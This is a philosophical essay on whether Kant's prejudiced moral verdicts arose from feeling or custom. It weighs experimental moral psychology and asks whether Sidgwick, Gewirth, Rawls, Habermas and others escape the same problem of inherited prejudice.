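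The explanation fits some of Kant's verdicts much better than others. Greene himself makes an exception for the lie to the murderer, where he thinks Kant "sticks to his theory and rejects the intuitive response". The death sentence for the unmarried mother is a mixed case, because Kant felt the force of the plea for her but kept the penalty. It is hard to see why the thought of a barber voting would cause alarm. Kant's views of servants and wives seem to come more from living in a household where other people did the work. Contempt may have shaped his ranking of the races, but contempt held for decades and supported with references is different from a sudden feeling of disgust.

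### Verdicts that outlast their reasons

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt goes further than Greene. He thinks that all kinds of moral reasoning mostly come after the verdict. In 1993 he and two Brazilian colleagues told 360 adults and children in Brazil and the United States about acts that were offensive but harmless, such as a family eating its dog after a car killed it, or a woman cleaning her bathroom with an old flag. The researchers asked participants whether each act was wrong, whether it hurt anyone and whether seeing it would bother them. The answers about being bothered predicted condemnation better than the answers about harm did.

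The groups also differed a great deal. In one story, a son promises his dying mother to visit her grave every week, but then is too busy to go. Among richer and better-educated adults, between 3 and 7 per cent in each city said that someone should stop or punish him. Among poorer adults, the figure ranged from 20 per cent in Philadelphia to 57 per cent in Recife. Greene takes this as a sign that education strengthens people's control over their first reactions. It may equally mean that people learn from those around them what to be upset by. If so, feeling and custom are compatible explanations of Kant's verdicts, since he could have learned his revulsion at sex between men from people in Königsberg.

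Other experiments tried to induce the feeling. Thalia Wheatley and Haidt hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust when they read a particular word, such as "often", and to forget why. These people judged second cousins who sleep together more harshly when the story contained their word. Some also found fault with a student representative who "often picks" topics of general interest for discussion. One said he seemed to be "up to something". In another study, people who filled in a questionnaire at a filthy desk made harsher judgments, but only if they were unusually aware of their own bodily states. But when Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin pooled the experiments on disgust unrelated to the act being judged in 2015, they found a small average effect, which disappeared once they allowed for journals' preference for positive results.

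Haidt's most famous case is about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who sleep together once on holiday, use two kinds of contraception and come to no harm. Most people immediately say that this was wrong and then look for a reason. They mention birth defects, then remember the contraception, or they say that the two will suffer emotionally, which the story rules out. Many end by saying that they know it is wrong but can't explain why. Haidt and his colleagues called this "moral dumbfounding". Kant's remarks on masturbation sound rather similar, although he went on to give an argument.

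The evidence is weaker than the story's fame suggests. *Moral dumbfounding*, by Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000), is a 29-page departmental report from Lund University, based on interviews with about thirty students. Butterfill notes in his lecture notes, *Moral Psychology*, that this most cited evidence is unpublished. *Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement* (2018), a doctoral thesis from Limerick, found that the direct evidence came from this one study.

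Its interpretation is also open to dispute. *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015) re-examined the case and challenged the idea that people had no reasons for their verdicts. Readers may not believe the assurance that nobody got hurt. Even if they do, an act can be wrong because it was risky. A man who drives home drunk and meets no other cars has harmed nobody, but we still have good reason to blame him. People may also have reasons that they can't put into words when questioned, just as most English speakers can hear that "a wooden old table" is wrong without being able to state the rule. Haidt's interviews show that people are bad at defending some of their verdicts, but not that those verdicts had no grounds.

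### Berker's objections

Berker, a philosopher at Harvard, thinks Greene's experiments support less than Greene claims. The difference in answering times came partly from cases that were hardly dilemmas. In one, a young architect wonders whether to push his unpleasant boss off a building. Almost everyone said no immediately, which brought down the average time for disapproval. When Greene's team left such cases out, they found no reliable difference. Four other researchers reanalysed the data in 2009 and agreed that the prediction had failed.

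The sorting of the dilemmas was also doubtful. Guy Kahane and Nicholas Shackel asked five moral philosophers to classify them, and a majority thought that only five of the nineteen personal dilemmas set a deontological option against a consequentialist one. The philosopher Frances Kamm had described a case where five people sit on a giant turntable in the trolley's path. You can swing them to safety by pushing the turntable, but it will crush a bystander. Kamm thinks it is permissible to push it, although you would be causing the harm directly. Greene has accepted that his way of separating personal from impersonal cases does not work.

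A further difficulty is that one brain area associated with emotion was more active when people gave the *consequentialist* answer to personal dilemmas. Greene replies that those emotions are like a currency for weighing things up rather than like an alarm, but Berker sees no experimental support for this distinction. According to the Diversity Reading List's summary, Nora Heinzelmann argues in *Deontology defended* (2018) that the evidence fits at least as well with the view that emotion determines all moral judgements.

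Greene replied in a set of notes that Berker's account of the science was extremely misleading and put most of the relevant evidence in footnotes. Some of that evidence supports Greene's theory. Patients with damage to a brain area involved in emotion approved of personal harms more often than other people did, and people who had just watched a comedy clip were more likely to approve of the harm in the footbridge case. But when Greene's team gave people a distracting task, their consequentialist answers became slower but not rarer, and his theory would predict both.

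Later tests have given the theory less support. People evidently do have quick moral reactions, but these don't all favour Kant's side. In 2012 Kahane and colleagues added dilemmas in which the consequentialist answer is the intuitive one, such as telling a lie to spare someone harm. They found that differences in brain activity depended mostly on whether an answer was intuitive, and much less on which kind of moral theory it fitted. By this standard, Kant's refusal to lie to the murderer would be an effortful judgement and Bentham's answer the easy one. Bence Bago and Wim De Neys reported in 2019 that people who chose the consequentialist answer after reflection had often already given it when they had to answer quickly.

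Berker's main objection would apply even if the experiments were perfect. If deontological judgements come from emotion, that alone doesn't discredit them, because emotions may be a way of noticing what matters. Nor does it help to say that the emotions evolved, since our capacity for calculating consequences presumably evolved too. Greene's better argument is that these emotions respond to whether a harm is close at hand, and that closeness makes no moral difference. But the second claim is a moral judgement, which brain scans can't establish. Once we accept it, we can criticise people for caring about closeness without knowing which part of the brain is involved. A deontologist can also reply with a moral judgement, for instance that consequentialists ignore the difference between one person's loss and another's.

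Königs (2018) notes that Greene has since changed his argument. In a 2014 article, Greene compared emotions to the automatic settings of a camera, which work well for familiar scenes and badly for new ones. The revised argument holds that we should distrust quick reactions mainly when we face problems that neither evolution nor experience has prepared us for. Sex and household authority are not new problems, so this argument applies less to Kant than the original did.

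Berker's objection helps Kant less than it helps many other philosophers. A philosopher who trusts moral feeling can admit that his verdict came from disgust and still defend it. But Kant held that duty must not rest on feeling. If his only real support for a verdict was an aversion, then by his own standard he had no support for it, whether or not disgust is reliable.

### "What if everybody did that?"

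Greene concedes that someone could reach a deontological verdict through genuine reasoning, by asking whether a maxim could serve as a universal law, but he doubts that people usually do. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (2020), Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues found that some people reason in a similar way without being prompted.

They needed a case that the usual explanations could not account for. In their story, twenty holidaymakers fish in a lake, and a powerful new hook comes on sale. If one or two people use it, the fish population will be fine, but if more than seven do, the fish will die out. John wants to use the hook and knows for certain that nobody else will, so his using it will harm nobody. It also breaks no rule. In one version, the others have no interest in catching more fish. In the other, they would all like to use the hook but have decided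 not to, for the sake of the lake.

If people judged only by results or existing rules, they should judge the two versions the same way. Of 608 participants, 76 per cent of those who read the first version thought John's act acceptable, compared with 44 per cent for the second. Participants might have inferred a norm against the hook from the others' restraint, so in another study everyone else always refrained out of attachment to traditional fishing. In that study, 93 per cent accepted John's act when the hook could never endanger the fish, but only 51 per cent did when wide use would wipe them out. Participants seem to have imagined what would happen if everyone felt free to do as John did.

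The wording "felt free to" resolves an old puzzle for the universal-law test. Society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, but if everyone felt free to become one, most people would still do something else. Similarly, the Sunday tennis player's neighbours already feel free to join him but prefer to go to church.

Levine and colleagues do not claim that this is the main way people make moral judgements. About a third of the adults appeared to use it, and the researchers excluded 394 of the 1,000 recruits from the first fishing study for failing questions about the story. Children aged four to eleven showed a similar pattern in a simpler version about taking stones from a path, though most of those who heard both stories gave the same answer to each. The adults were not quite following Kant either. When John ran a tour boat and would lose nothing if the fish died, people still condemned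 him in the second version. They cared about what would happen to everyone on the lake, which is nearer to Mill's version of the principle. Kant's test, as Korsgaard reads it, is whether John's own plan would defeat itself. A later paper, *How do People Universalize?*, uses the example of someone who jumps a queue to examine how people manage to imagine a world without queues, given how complicated it would be.

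These results refute the claim that moral reasoning only ever justifies verdicts people have already reached by feeling. However, the researchers chose their cases, such as the use of a fishing hook, partly because they arouse little feeling. People may universalise when judging fishing and taxes but still rely on disgust when judging sex, and Kant may have done so too.

### Are philosophers any different?

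In 2012, Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested whether professional philosophers, whose job is to examine arguments, resist such influences better than other people do. They gave more than three hundred philosophers, along with other academics and people outside universities, pairs of cases like the switch and the footbridge, and varied which came first. People who have just condemned pushing the stranger tend to judge the switch more severely. The order can't affect which act is right, but it swayed the philosophers as much as the other participants.

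The order of the cases also affected the general principles that the philosophers endorsed afterwards, such as the principle that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect. Of the experimental results, this comes closest to Nietzsche's joke, because the philosophers appear to have fitted their principle to the verdicts they had just given. In a second study, published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait and encouraged them to think about other ways of describing the case. This did not reduce the effect, even among philosophers who called themselves experts on the question. But feeling need not be the cause. Someone who has condemned one killing may judge the next one harshly to be consistent, which is a kind of reasoning, though a poor one if chance decided which case came first.

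Schwitzgebel has also compared how ethicists and other professors behave, mostly in studies with Joshua Rust. *The Moral Lives of Ethicists* (Schwitzgebel, 2015) reports results on voting, replying to students' emails, stealing library books, giving blood and telephoning one's mother, among other things. Ethicists as a group did not behave better on any of the main measures, and overall they did not behave worse either.

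In a survey of professors in five American states, 60 per cent of ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, against 19 per cent of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37 per cent of the ethicists had eaten it at their last evening meal, about the same as the other professors. Ethicists also thought that a typical professor should give 7 per cent of income to charity, while professors outside philosophy said 5 per cent, but both groups reported giving 4 per cent. These gaps between belief and conduct are embarrassing for ethicists, but they don't fit the theory of rationalisation. Someone who only wanted to justify eating meat would have concluded that it was acceptable. Some of the ethicists may have disapproved of meat before they took up ethics, but arguments probably persuaded at least some of them to accept an inconvenient conclusion, even if they kept eating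 meat.

Schwitzgebel also looked at Nazi Germany, since philosophy might help more with large moral questions than with littering or late emails. Using George Leaman's list of German philosophy professors, he counted 179 who had qualified for a university career by 1932. Fifty-eight of them, or 32 per cent, joined the Nazi party, the SA or the SS. Estimates of party membership among all German professors run from 21 to 25 per cent. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the count for philosophers includes the two paramilitary organisations and the pressure to join may have varied between subjects. The Nazis dismissed, imprisoned or otherwise severely punished another 52 of the philosophers, some for their politics and others because they had Jewish relatives. Schwitzgebel concludes only that philosophers were no less likely than other professors to join.

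Reading Kant evidently did not keep philosophers from supporting Nazism. In 1935 *Kant-Studien*, a leading German philosophy journal, came out under new editors. Its preface, signed by H. Heyse, professor of philosophy at Kant's own university in Königsberg, pledged the journal to the "German Revolution" and claimed the true spirit of Kant's philosophy for the cause.

A contest that Schwitzgebel and Cushman announced in 2019 provided some evidence that moral arguments can change what people do. Earlier research in Schwitzgebel's laboratory had suggested that moving stories persuade people to give to charity and that abstract arguments do not, so he and Cushman offered a prize for a more effective argument. Participants read either an entry or a passage on an unrelated subject, then decided how much of a possible $10 bonus to donate. Peter Singer and Matthew Lindauer won with a short text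 about trachoma, an infection that slowly blinds children in poor countries and is cheap to treat. They pointed out that most of us would pay at least $25,000 to save our own child's sight if we could, and argued that another child's suffering must matter more than a thousandth as much. Their readers gave about $4 on average, compared with about $2.60 for people who read the unrelated passage.

An argument can therefore change what people do, at least for a few minutes and when only a few dollars are involved. This one appeals to feeling, since it asks readers to imagine their own child going blind. But the arithmetic matters too, because it shows readers that a concern they already have can't consistently be limited to their own family. Hippel and Condorcet argued similarly about women.

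Schwitzgebel thinks philosophical reflection changes people, but in directions that nobody can predict, sometimes towards insight and sometimes deeper into their illusions. He calls two other views of philosophy too simple. One is that people hold their views for emotional and social reasons and bring in Kant or Mill afterwards. The other is that reading such authors makes us more humane and harder to fool.

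### From Kant's bad arguments to his abstract ones

The bad arguments on Schwitzgebel's list make him distrust Kant's abstract ones too, since there we can't spot a mistake by noticing that the conclusion is odious. He is especially suspicious of Kant's claim that his formulas of the categorical imperative all express the same law, and of the "transcendental deduction" in the *Critique of Pure Reason*, which is supposed to prove that certain basic concepts, such as cause, must apply to everything we experience.

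He admits that he is probably wrong, because generations of able readers have found these arguments worth the effort. But he doubts that Kant specialists are neutral judges. People who devote a career to Kant probably trusted him more than most to begin with, and they are reluctant to decide that they wasted their time.

If Kant was careless in the arguments we can check, that is some reason to be wary of the rest. But Schwitzgebel chose the verdicts on his list because they were odious, so they are not a fair sample. A fair sample would include Kant's arguments against false promises and colonial conquest, which most readers today find convincing. His worst arguments are also concentrated on sex, women and race, where he had strong feelings or comfortable assumptions to protect. His theory of cause and effect did not obviously support any Prussian custom. Still, he badly wanted to refute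 the sceptics, and he may have accepted weak proofs in metaphysics, as he did in ethics, because he liked their conclusions.

Suspicion of this kind is a reason to reread an argument, but we should then judge the argument by what we find. Korsgaard, a very sympathetic reader of Kant, has already checked the claim about the formulas. If she is right that they give different answers about the lie to the murderer, Schwitzgebel's suspicion was correct in this instance, but we know that from her analysis, not from anything Kant wrote about masturbation.

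## Do other attempts to base morality on reason face the same problem?

If Kant's arguments deserve a suspicious rereading, so may those of other philosophers who appeal to reason. His mistakes suggest a general argument:

1. Everyone who reasons about morality has already picked up moral convictions from the people around them.
2. A principle abstract enough to rest on reason alone yields a verdict about a particular case only when someone adds further premises.
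3. People tend to take these premises from the convictions they already hold, without noticing that they do so.
4. Therefore the verdicts that people derive from such principles will probably include some prejudices of their society, and they will find it hard to tell which ones.

Nobody seriously disputes that people start with inherited convictions, and Kant himself said that morality needs anthropology for its application. The claim that people don't notice where their premises come from is psychological and has exceptions. For instance, Kant's ban on lying to a murderer went against educated opinion. The conclusion is also limited, because a principle can be sound even if people apply it badly. A philosopher can respond by looking for a principle that needs fewer added premises, or a procedure that makes people notice the premises they add.

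### Hamann and Herder on language

Two men who knew Kant thought that custom affects the principle as well as its application. One was Johann Georg Hamann, a friend of Kant's in Königsberg, who answered the *Critique of Pure Reason* in a short essay, "Metacritique on the Purism of Reason". As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Johann Georg Hamann (1730—1788)* explains, he argued that all use of reason depends on language, and that words have meaning only in relation to a time and place. Kant's conclusions require readers to accept many technical terms, such as "a priori", and Hamann denied that anyone could simply invent a universal philosophical language.

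Hamann never published the essay, but he sent it to Herder, who published a much longer "metacritique" of his own in 1799. Herder held that people cannot think beyond the limits of their language, and that each language has grown out of the history of its speakers.

Although we reason in words, our conclusions can hold for people who speak other languages. Seven and five make twelve in Japanese as well as in German. Moral vocabulary is less reliable. Kant could write *Mensch* and leave out Africans, and his argument about the murderer depended on what he chose to call a lie. In both cases he could use a premise without stating it. Hamann therefore helps to explain why people overlook their own premises, but he does not show that nobody can find them. Kleingeld found the exceptions hidden in *Mensch* by comparing the passages where Kant used the word.

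In a letter, Hamann also replied to Kant's essay on enlightenment, which had called people's immaturity self-incurred. Hamann blamed their guardians, including enlighteners like Kant, who thought themselves more rational than ordinary people and told them what to think. The criticism was shrewd, because Kant made husbands the guardians of their wives. But Hamann wanted culture, tradition and faith to guide people instead, and these were the source of many of the prejudices.

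### Sidgwick's axioms

Henry Sidgwick, a utilitarian, looked in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) for moral principles that anyone who understood them would see to be true. He knew that custom could make a rule look more certain than it was, so he required a self-evident principle to be clear, survive careful reflection, be consistent with the other principles and have general agreement.

Sidgwick's principle of justice is that if it would be wrong for B to treat A in a certain way, it can be right for A to treat B that way only if some difference in their natures or circumstances gives a reasonable ground for it. The mere fact that they are two different people is not such a ground. His principle of prudence is that we should not prefer a smaller good now to a greater one later. His principle of benevolence rests on the thought that one person's good matters no more than another's from "the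 point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe".

Sidgwick admitted that these principles are too abstract to settle particular duties. He also said that custom had given other rules a "merely illusory air of self-evidence", including the rules about telling the truth and keeping promises. He thought these rules might well be right but needed a justification, which he looked for in their effects on happiness. He was therefore more careful than Kant about which principles he credited to reason.

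Sidgwick's principle of justice still leaves room for prejudice in the words "reasonable ground". Kant could have accepted the principle and answered that women's nature was a reasonable ground for treating them differently. Sidgwick saw that the principle only puts the burden of proof on whoever treats another person differently. That still helps, because Kant never offered much proof. General agreement is a less helpful test, since Hippel's claims about women would have failed it in 1792.

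Sidgwick's politics show how prejudice can affect the way someone applies such axioms. He campaigned for women's higher education and helped to found Newnham College, Cambridge. But he also wrote that civilising the world was the "legitimate business on utilitarian principles" of civilised nations, even though the peoples they absorbed would see their acts as aggression. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Sidgwick* (2004), he considered it an open question whether the "lower races" were inherently lower, and would have banned intermarriage if evidence showed that it debased the "superior" race. His axiom gives a colonised person's happiness the same weight as a colonist's, but his case for empire came from his beliefs about which peoples could make others happier, and he had learned much of that from other Victorians.

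People had predicted that freed slaves in Jamaica would work only as much as they needed to live, and Kant had read a similar claim in Tobin. John Stuart Mill wrote that if they had done so, they would have sunk into a condition "more barbarous, though less unhappy" than slavery. A utilitarian who cared only about the amount of happiness should have called that an improvement. Mill could answer that he ranked some kinds of happiness above others, but then the ranking depends on what an Englishman of his time considered civilised.

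Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, defend the axiom of benevolence by asking where moral beliefs come from. Sidgwick had despaired because reason seemed to support both egoism and equal concern for everyone. They reply that evolution explains why we favour ourselves and our families, whether or not we ought to, but does not explain a belief in equal concern for strangers. They therefore call this belief a rational insight rather than an evolved intuition.

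*Evolution and Impartiality* (Kahane 2014) grants them this but points out that it achieves little. They admit that an instruction to count everyone's good equally is "empty of content" until someone specifies what is good for people. The belief that pain is bad is among the easiest to explain by evolution, because animals that enjoyed being injured would have left few descendants. So if an evolutionary origin discredits our partiality, it also discredits the belief that pain is bad, and the principle of benevolence relies on that belief for its content. *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology* (Andes 2019) argues that the principle itself is open to the same kind of attack.

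Custom can influence moral reasoning at the point Kahane identifies. Sidgwick concluded that only desirable states of consciousness are good in themselves. He supported this partly by comparing "the ordinary judgments of mankind", but as a Victorian professor he had only a limited sample of them.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer also find support for universal benevolence in Jewish, Christian, Confucian, Buddhist and Hindu thinkers. Such wide agreement would be good evidence that the principle is not just a product of one culture. Crisp (2025), in a paper with the same title as theirs, objects that these traditions mostly tie our duties to roles and to what others have done for us, which is far from Sidgwick's impersonal principle. Crisp does accept a weaker version. If two acts would cause the same injustice and differ only in how much happiness they produce, Crisp thinks no reasonable person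 could deny that there is a reason to choose the one that produces more. This weaker principle is hard to dismiss as a Victorian custom, but it decides very few real cases.

### Gewirth's derivation of rights

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth (1912–2004) did not want to rely on intuitions at all. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), he tried to show that anyone who acts for a purpose must accept human rights or contradict himself. By "freedom" he meant control over one's own behaviour, and by "well-being" the conditions that people generally need to succeed in what they do, such as life, health and food. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* gives the steps as each agent would have to think them:

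1. My freedom and well-being are necessary goods, because I need them to achieve any purpose.
2. I must have freedom and well-being.
3. Other people should not interfere with my having them.
4. I have rights to freedom and well-being.
5. All agents have rights to freedom and well-being, because I claimed mine only on the ground that I am an agent.

Even a burglar has to go through these steps, since he considers his purpose worth achieving and needs freedom to pursue it. Gewirth claims that every rational agent must accept that rights exist, but he doesn't claim to have proved that they do.

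Alasdair MacIntyre objected that needing something does not give anyone a right to it. *The Grounds of Human Rights* (Slattery, 2021) explains that Gewirth agreed about other people's needs but thought that one's own are different, because nobody can calmly accept the loss of what he needs in order to act at all. This reply does not fully answer the objection. Two shipwrecked sailors may each need the only plank, and each may want the other to let go, without either thinking that the other has a duty to do so.

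MacIntyre also argued that the idea of a right is a local invention. In a chapter of *After Virtue* that appears online in Church Life Journal as *The Fractured Metaphysics of Protests*, he writes that no ancient or medieval language had an expression for "a right" before about 1400. He admits that this does not disprove human rights, and concludes only that nobody could have known about them then. Even that goes too far, because a serf whose lord burned down his house could know that the lord had wronged him without having a word for what the lord had violated. MacIntyre also compares human rights to witches and unicorns, on the separate ground that every attempt to justify belief in them has failed. *Natural Rights and Human Vulnerability* (2002) argues that his own ethics may need something like human rights to protect vulnerable people.

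Kant wrote "every human being" but made exceptions. Gewirth has a better defence against prejudice if his argument works, because it gives a reason why nobody can make exceptions of this kind. Suppose a man says he has rights only because he is male. He must then accept that he would have none if he were not. But he would still be an agent who needed freedom, and he has already agreed that such an agent must claim it. Notes for an ethics course at Pomona College (2021) use this step to rule out being "a male" or "an American" as the ground of one's rights.

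Prejudice could still affect who counts as an agent. Gewirth held that beings who are only partly capable of agency, such as young children, have rights in proportion to their capacity. A husband who believed his wife was like a child could use this rule to give her fewer rights than he gave himself. Gewirth's list of necessary goods is also open to dispute, since it includes education, income and self-esteem as things that help an agent achieve more. Regan argues that an agent need not value nearly as broad a freedom as Gewirth supposes. A nun who has vowed obedience, for example, may have no use for the freedom to change careers. *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights* (2024) replies that a prudent agent must consider what agents in general need, not only the purposes she happens to have now.

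### Rawls, Okin and Mills

John Rawls asked readers of *A Theory of Justice* (1971) to imagine people choosing the basic rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". In this "original position", they know general facts about economics and psychology, but not their own class, talents, religion or plans. Rawls argued that they would choose equal basic liberties and fair opportunities, and would allow inequalities of wealth only if these benefited the worst-off. He presented the original position as an interpretation of Kant's idea of autonomy. The veil gives people a selfish reason to be fair, since someone who might turn out to be a servant has to consider how a rule would affect servants.

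Rawls nevertheless described the people behind the veil as heads of families, and he assumed that the family, in some form, is just. In *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989), the political philosopher Susan Moller Okin objected that he never examined justice within it. Someone who might turn out to be a wife would want to know who would do the unpaid work and who would be poor after a divorce. Rawls's original list of what the veil hides did not mention sex, although he added it a few years later. Okin still found the original position useful, and she used it to criticise the family arrangements that Rawls had not examined.

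Charles Mills made a similar complaint about race. Rawls had said nobody in the original position would choose racist principles. But he focused on what a perfectly just society would be like, and so said almost nothing about what the United States owed to the people it had enslaved and segregated. Mills thought this focus came more easily to white philosophers. He proposed letting the people behind the veil know that their society had a history of white domination, but not their own race. They would then have a reason to insist on repairing its effects, since they might be among those still suffering from them.

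Both critics show that people behind the veil, though they don't know who they are, still overlook what they have learned to ignore. Another weakness is that the "general facts" they are given may be false. If one of Kant's contemporaries had taken these from travel books, the people behind the veil would have accepted as fact that Africans could not govern themselves. They might then have agreed to place Africans under guardians as a sensible precaution.

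Rawls also tested his principles against moral judgements that people make calmly and confidently, and adjusted both until they agreed. He called the result "reflective equilibrium". Crisp rejects this method because it relies on "parochial evidence from the morality of our time", and recalls the philosopher Joseph Raz calling it "unreflective equilibrium". The criticism would be a more serious problem for Kant than for Rawls, because by the 1990s Rawls said that he was working from ideas already present in the public culture of democracies, so he no longer needed to show that reason alone led to his principles.

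### Habermas and real discussion

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas thought Kant was wrong to have each person test moral rules alone. Someone who asks whether he can will his maxim as a universal law has only his own idea of what everyone else could accept. Habermas held that a rule is valid only if everyone it affects could freely accept the foreseeable consequences of everyone following it, and that people have to find this out by discussion. He argued that anyone who seriously tries to convince others already assumes that all who can contribute may speak and that only the better argument should win. A man who gives women reasons why nobody should listen to women therefore contradicts an assumption he makes by arguing with them.

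Of the four projects, this one protects most directly against Kant's kind of error. Kant classified wives, servants and Africans without having to defend his claims to them. In a real discussion, a widow who sold wigs could have asked him why she had no vote.

But custom also affects real discussions. The American philosopher Nancy Fraser pointed out that people have to agree that something is a public matter before they will discuss it, and that for a long time most of them treated wife-beating as a private one. It became a public issue after feminists first talked about it among themselves, in groups where they did not have to persuade men that the subject was worth raising. People may also accept a rule because they have never known another. Infants, animals and people not yet born cannot take part, so someone has to judge for them what would be acceptable, and that person's prejudices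 may affect the judgment, as Kant's may have affected his.

### Aristotle and Hume

Philosophers who never claimed to derive morality from pure reason did not clearly do better. Aristotle started from experience and from the opinions of ordinary and wise people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Sidgwick's admiration for how he gave "the Common Sense Morality of Greece, reduced to consistency by careful comparison". That morality allowed slavery, and in the *Politics* Aristotle argues that some people are slaves by nature, because they can follow another person's reasoning but cannot deliberate for themselves, and so are better off with a master.

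Aristotle knew that others disagreed with him about slavery, and he reports the view that it exists only by convention and rests on force. He also admits that the difference between natural slaves and free men is often not visible, since some slaves have the bodies of free men. Later in the Politics he recommends offering all slaves their freedom as a reward, which makes little sense if they cannot manage without masters. Like Kant, he kept his view despite having noticed the evidence against it.

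David Hume based morality on feeling and was famous for demanding evidence. Yet in 1753 he added a footnote to his essay "Of National Characters", saying that he suspected black people of being naturally inferior to whites. Kant repeated Hume's challenge to name a talented African. Hume had heard of one candidate, Francis Williams of Jamaica, who wrote Latin verse, but he suggested that people admired Williams as they would a parrot that speaks a few words plainly. He later revised the note without giving up the claim about black people. He had also written that we sympathise less with people who are distant from us or unlike us, and that we should correct for this by taking a more general point of view, but he did not apply this correction to his own prejudice.

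The general argument therefore applies beyond theories of pure reason. Any theory needs premises about who people are and what harms them, and Mill and Sidgwick defended empire with the same principle of utility that Bentham had used to defend sex between men. Kant's theory carries a particular danger, because someone who thinks that reason has condemned an act has little motive to look for evidence in the act's favour. But it also gave his critics an advantage, because a slave could appeal to the humanity formula and would have found very little to appeal to in Greek common sense.

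### The argument from past error

If so many able people were confidently wrong, we probably are too. The philosopher Evan Williams develops this argument in "The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe" (2015). Almost every past society did things that we now consider terrible, and most of its members saw nothing wrong with them. We have no good reason to think that our society is an exception, so it is probably doing something terrible too.

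Williams adds that we can go wrong in many ways, because we have to be right about which beings matter, what is bad for them and what we owe them. Someone who was 95 per cent sure of each of their answers to fifteen independent questions would have about a 46 per cent chance of being right about all of them.

We have surely learned from earlier mistakes, but so had Condorcet, who still wanted to end slavery over decades. The argument does not make each of our moral beliefs doubtful, just as a reader who knows that a long book must contain a misprint can still trust almost every sentence. It also cannot support doubt about morality in general, because it depends on our knowing that slavery was wrong.

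Williams recommends more research into what we may be getting wrong, and institutions that can change quickly when we find out. Past errors were often convenient for the people who held them, and they concerned people who had little chance to object. This suggests that the way we treat prisoners or farm animals deserves more suspicion than our belief that parents should feed their children.

Crisp draws a more radical conclusion from disagreement among philosophers. He thinks that when equally good philosophers disagree, each should suspend judgement, even though his own view will still seem true to him. This may be sensible for disputes between utilitarians and their critics. But as a rule for public life, it would have discouraged the first abolitionists, because many intelligent people opposed them.

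### What it means to call a view a prejudice

A relativist who takes these failures to show that morality is only the customs of different societies cannot accuse Kant of prejudice. If morality were only custom, Kant's views on women would simply have been the customs of Prussia, and we could not say that he was mistaken. Calling a view a prejudice means that people hold it without good reason, which assumes that some reasons are better than others. The accusation therefore appeals to a standard beyond the customs of Prussia, and if the accuser's own society could be prejudiced too, the standard cannot be its customs either. This does not prove that we have found the right standard.

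Slattery discusses a story that suggests how people can move beyond their society's code. The psychiatrist Robert Coles met a fourteen-year-old white boy in the American South who had shouted abuse at the first black pupils in his school. After some weeks, the boy noticed how polite one of them was when insulted. When his friends cornered this pupil, he stopped them, and was surprised to hear himself say "I'm sorry." He came to oppose segregation only later.

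A sceptic could say that the boy and his friends had merely absorbed different mixtures of influences, and that neither side was right. Slattery finds this hard to accept, as most readers will. Slattery also notes that the boy drew on his community's morality rather than inventing a new one. He admired courage and good manners because his community did, and he extended its ordinary standard for treating a fellow pupil to someone it had left out.

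### Listening to other people

Kant recommended something similar in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment*, where he gives three maxims for good thinking: to think for oneself, to think from the standpoint of everyone else, and to think consistently (5:294–295). He says that a person who follows the second has a "broadened" way of thinking, however modest his talents. The advice is good, but Kant gave it two years after he had ranked the races in print. He meant that we should compare our judgements with the *possible* judgements of others, which we can do without asking them. He could therefore imagine what a woman or an African might think and be wrong about it.

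The American philosopher Michele Moody-Adams puts more weight on what other people say. In her work on culture and responsibility in the 1990s, she rejects the idea that a culture can make its members unable to see that a practice is wrong. Cultures contain disagreement, and the people who suffer under a practice usually object to it. She thinks that much of what looks like innocent blindness is "affected ignorance", in which people choose not to find out what they could and should know. Kant fits this description well, because he praised Tobin's testimony about freed slaves when Ramsay's answer was available in the same collection.

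Schwitzgebel describes how such ignorance can persist. A moralising person who looks down on others finds reasons to disregard them, so he never hears what is wrong with those reasons, even though he "would learn by listening".

Listening to dissenters does not settle whom to believe, since Fichte was one when he attacked civil rights for Jews. A better rule is to listen first to the people who have to live under an arrangement, because they know things about it that others don't. A maid in Königsberg knew more than Kant did about having a master. She could still have been wrong about what justice required, but Kant would have had to answer her.

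Frederick Douglass held people to the principles they professed. After escaping slavery, he at first agreed with the abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison that the US Constitution was a pro-slavery document, but by 1851 he had changed his mind. When the Supreme Court ruled in 1857 that the founders had not meant to include black people, Douglass replied that the Constitution's words are "we, the people", and "not we, the white people". He thought readers should go by its words and stated purposes, not by exceptions its authors had kept to themselves. *The Kant and Race Debate* (2023) turns to Douglass's change of mind for guidance on whether Kant's moral philosophy is racist at its core, and on how to use it if we know Kant himself was racist.

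Douglass's method has limits. The Constitution also contained clauses that counted slaves as three-fifths of a person and sent fugitives back to their owners, and he had to read these very generously. Much of what he said the text already meant was established in law only after a war and three amendments. A reader of Kant faces the same difficulty. One can apply the humanity formula to everyone, as its wording suggests, but even a generous reading can't remove "all women" from Kant's list of passive citizens. A Kantian has to say that Kant was wrong about that, and can use Kant's own formula to explain why.
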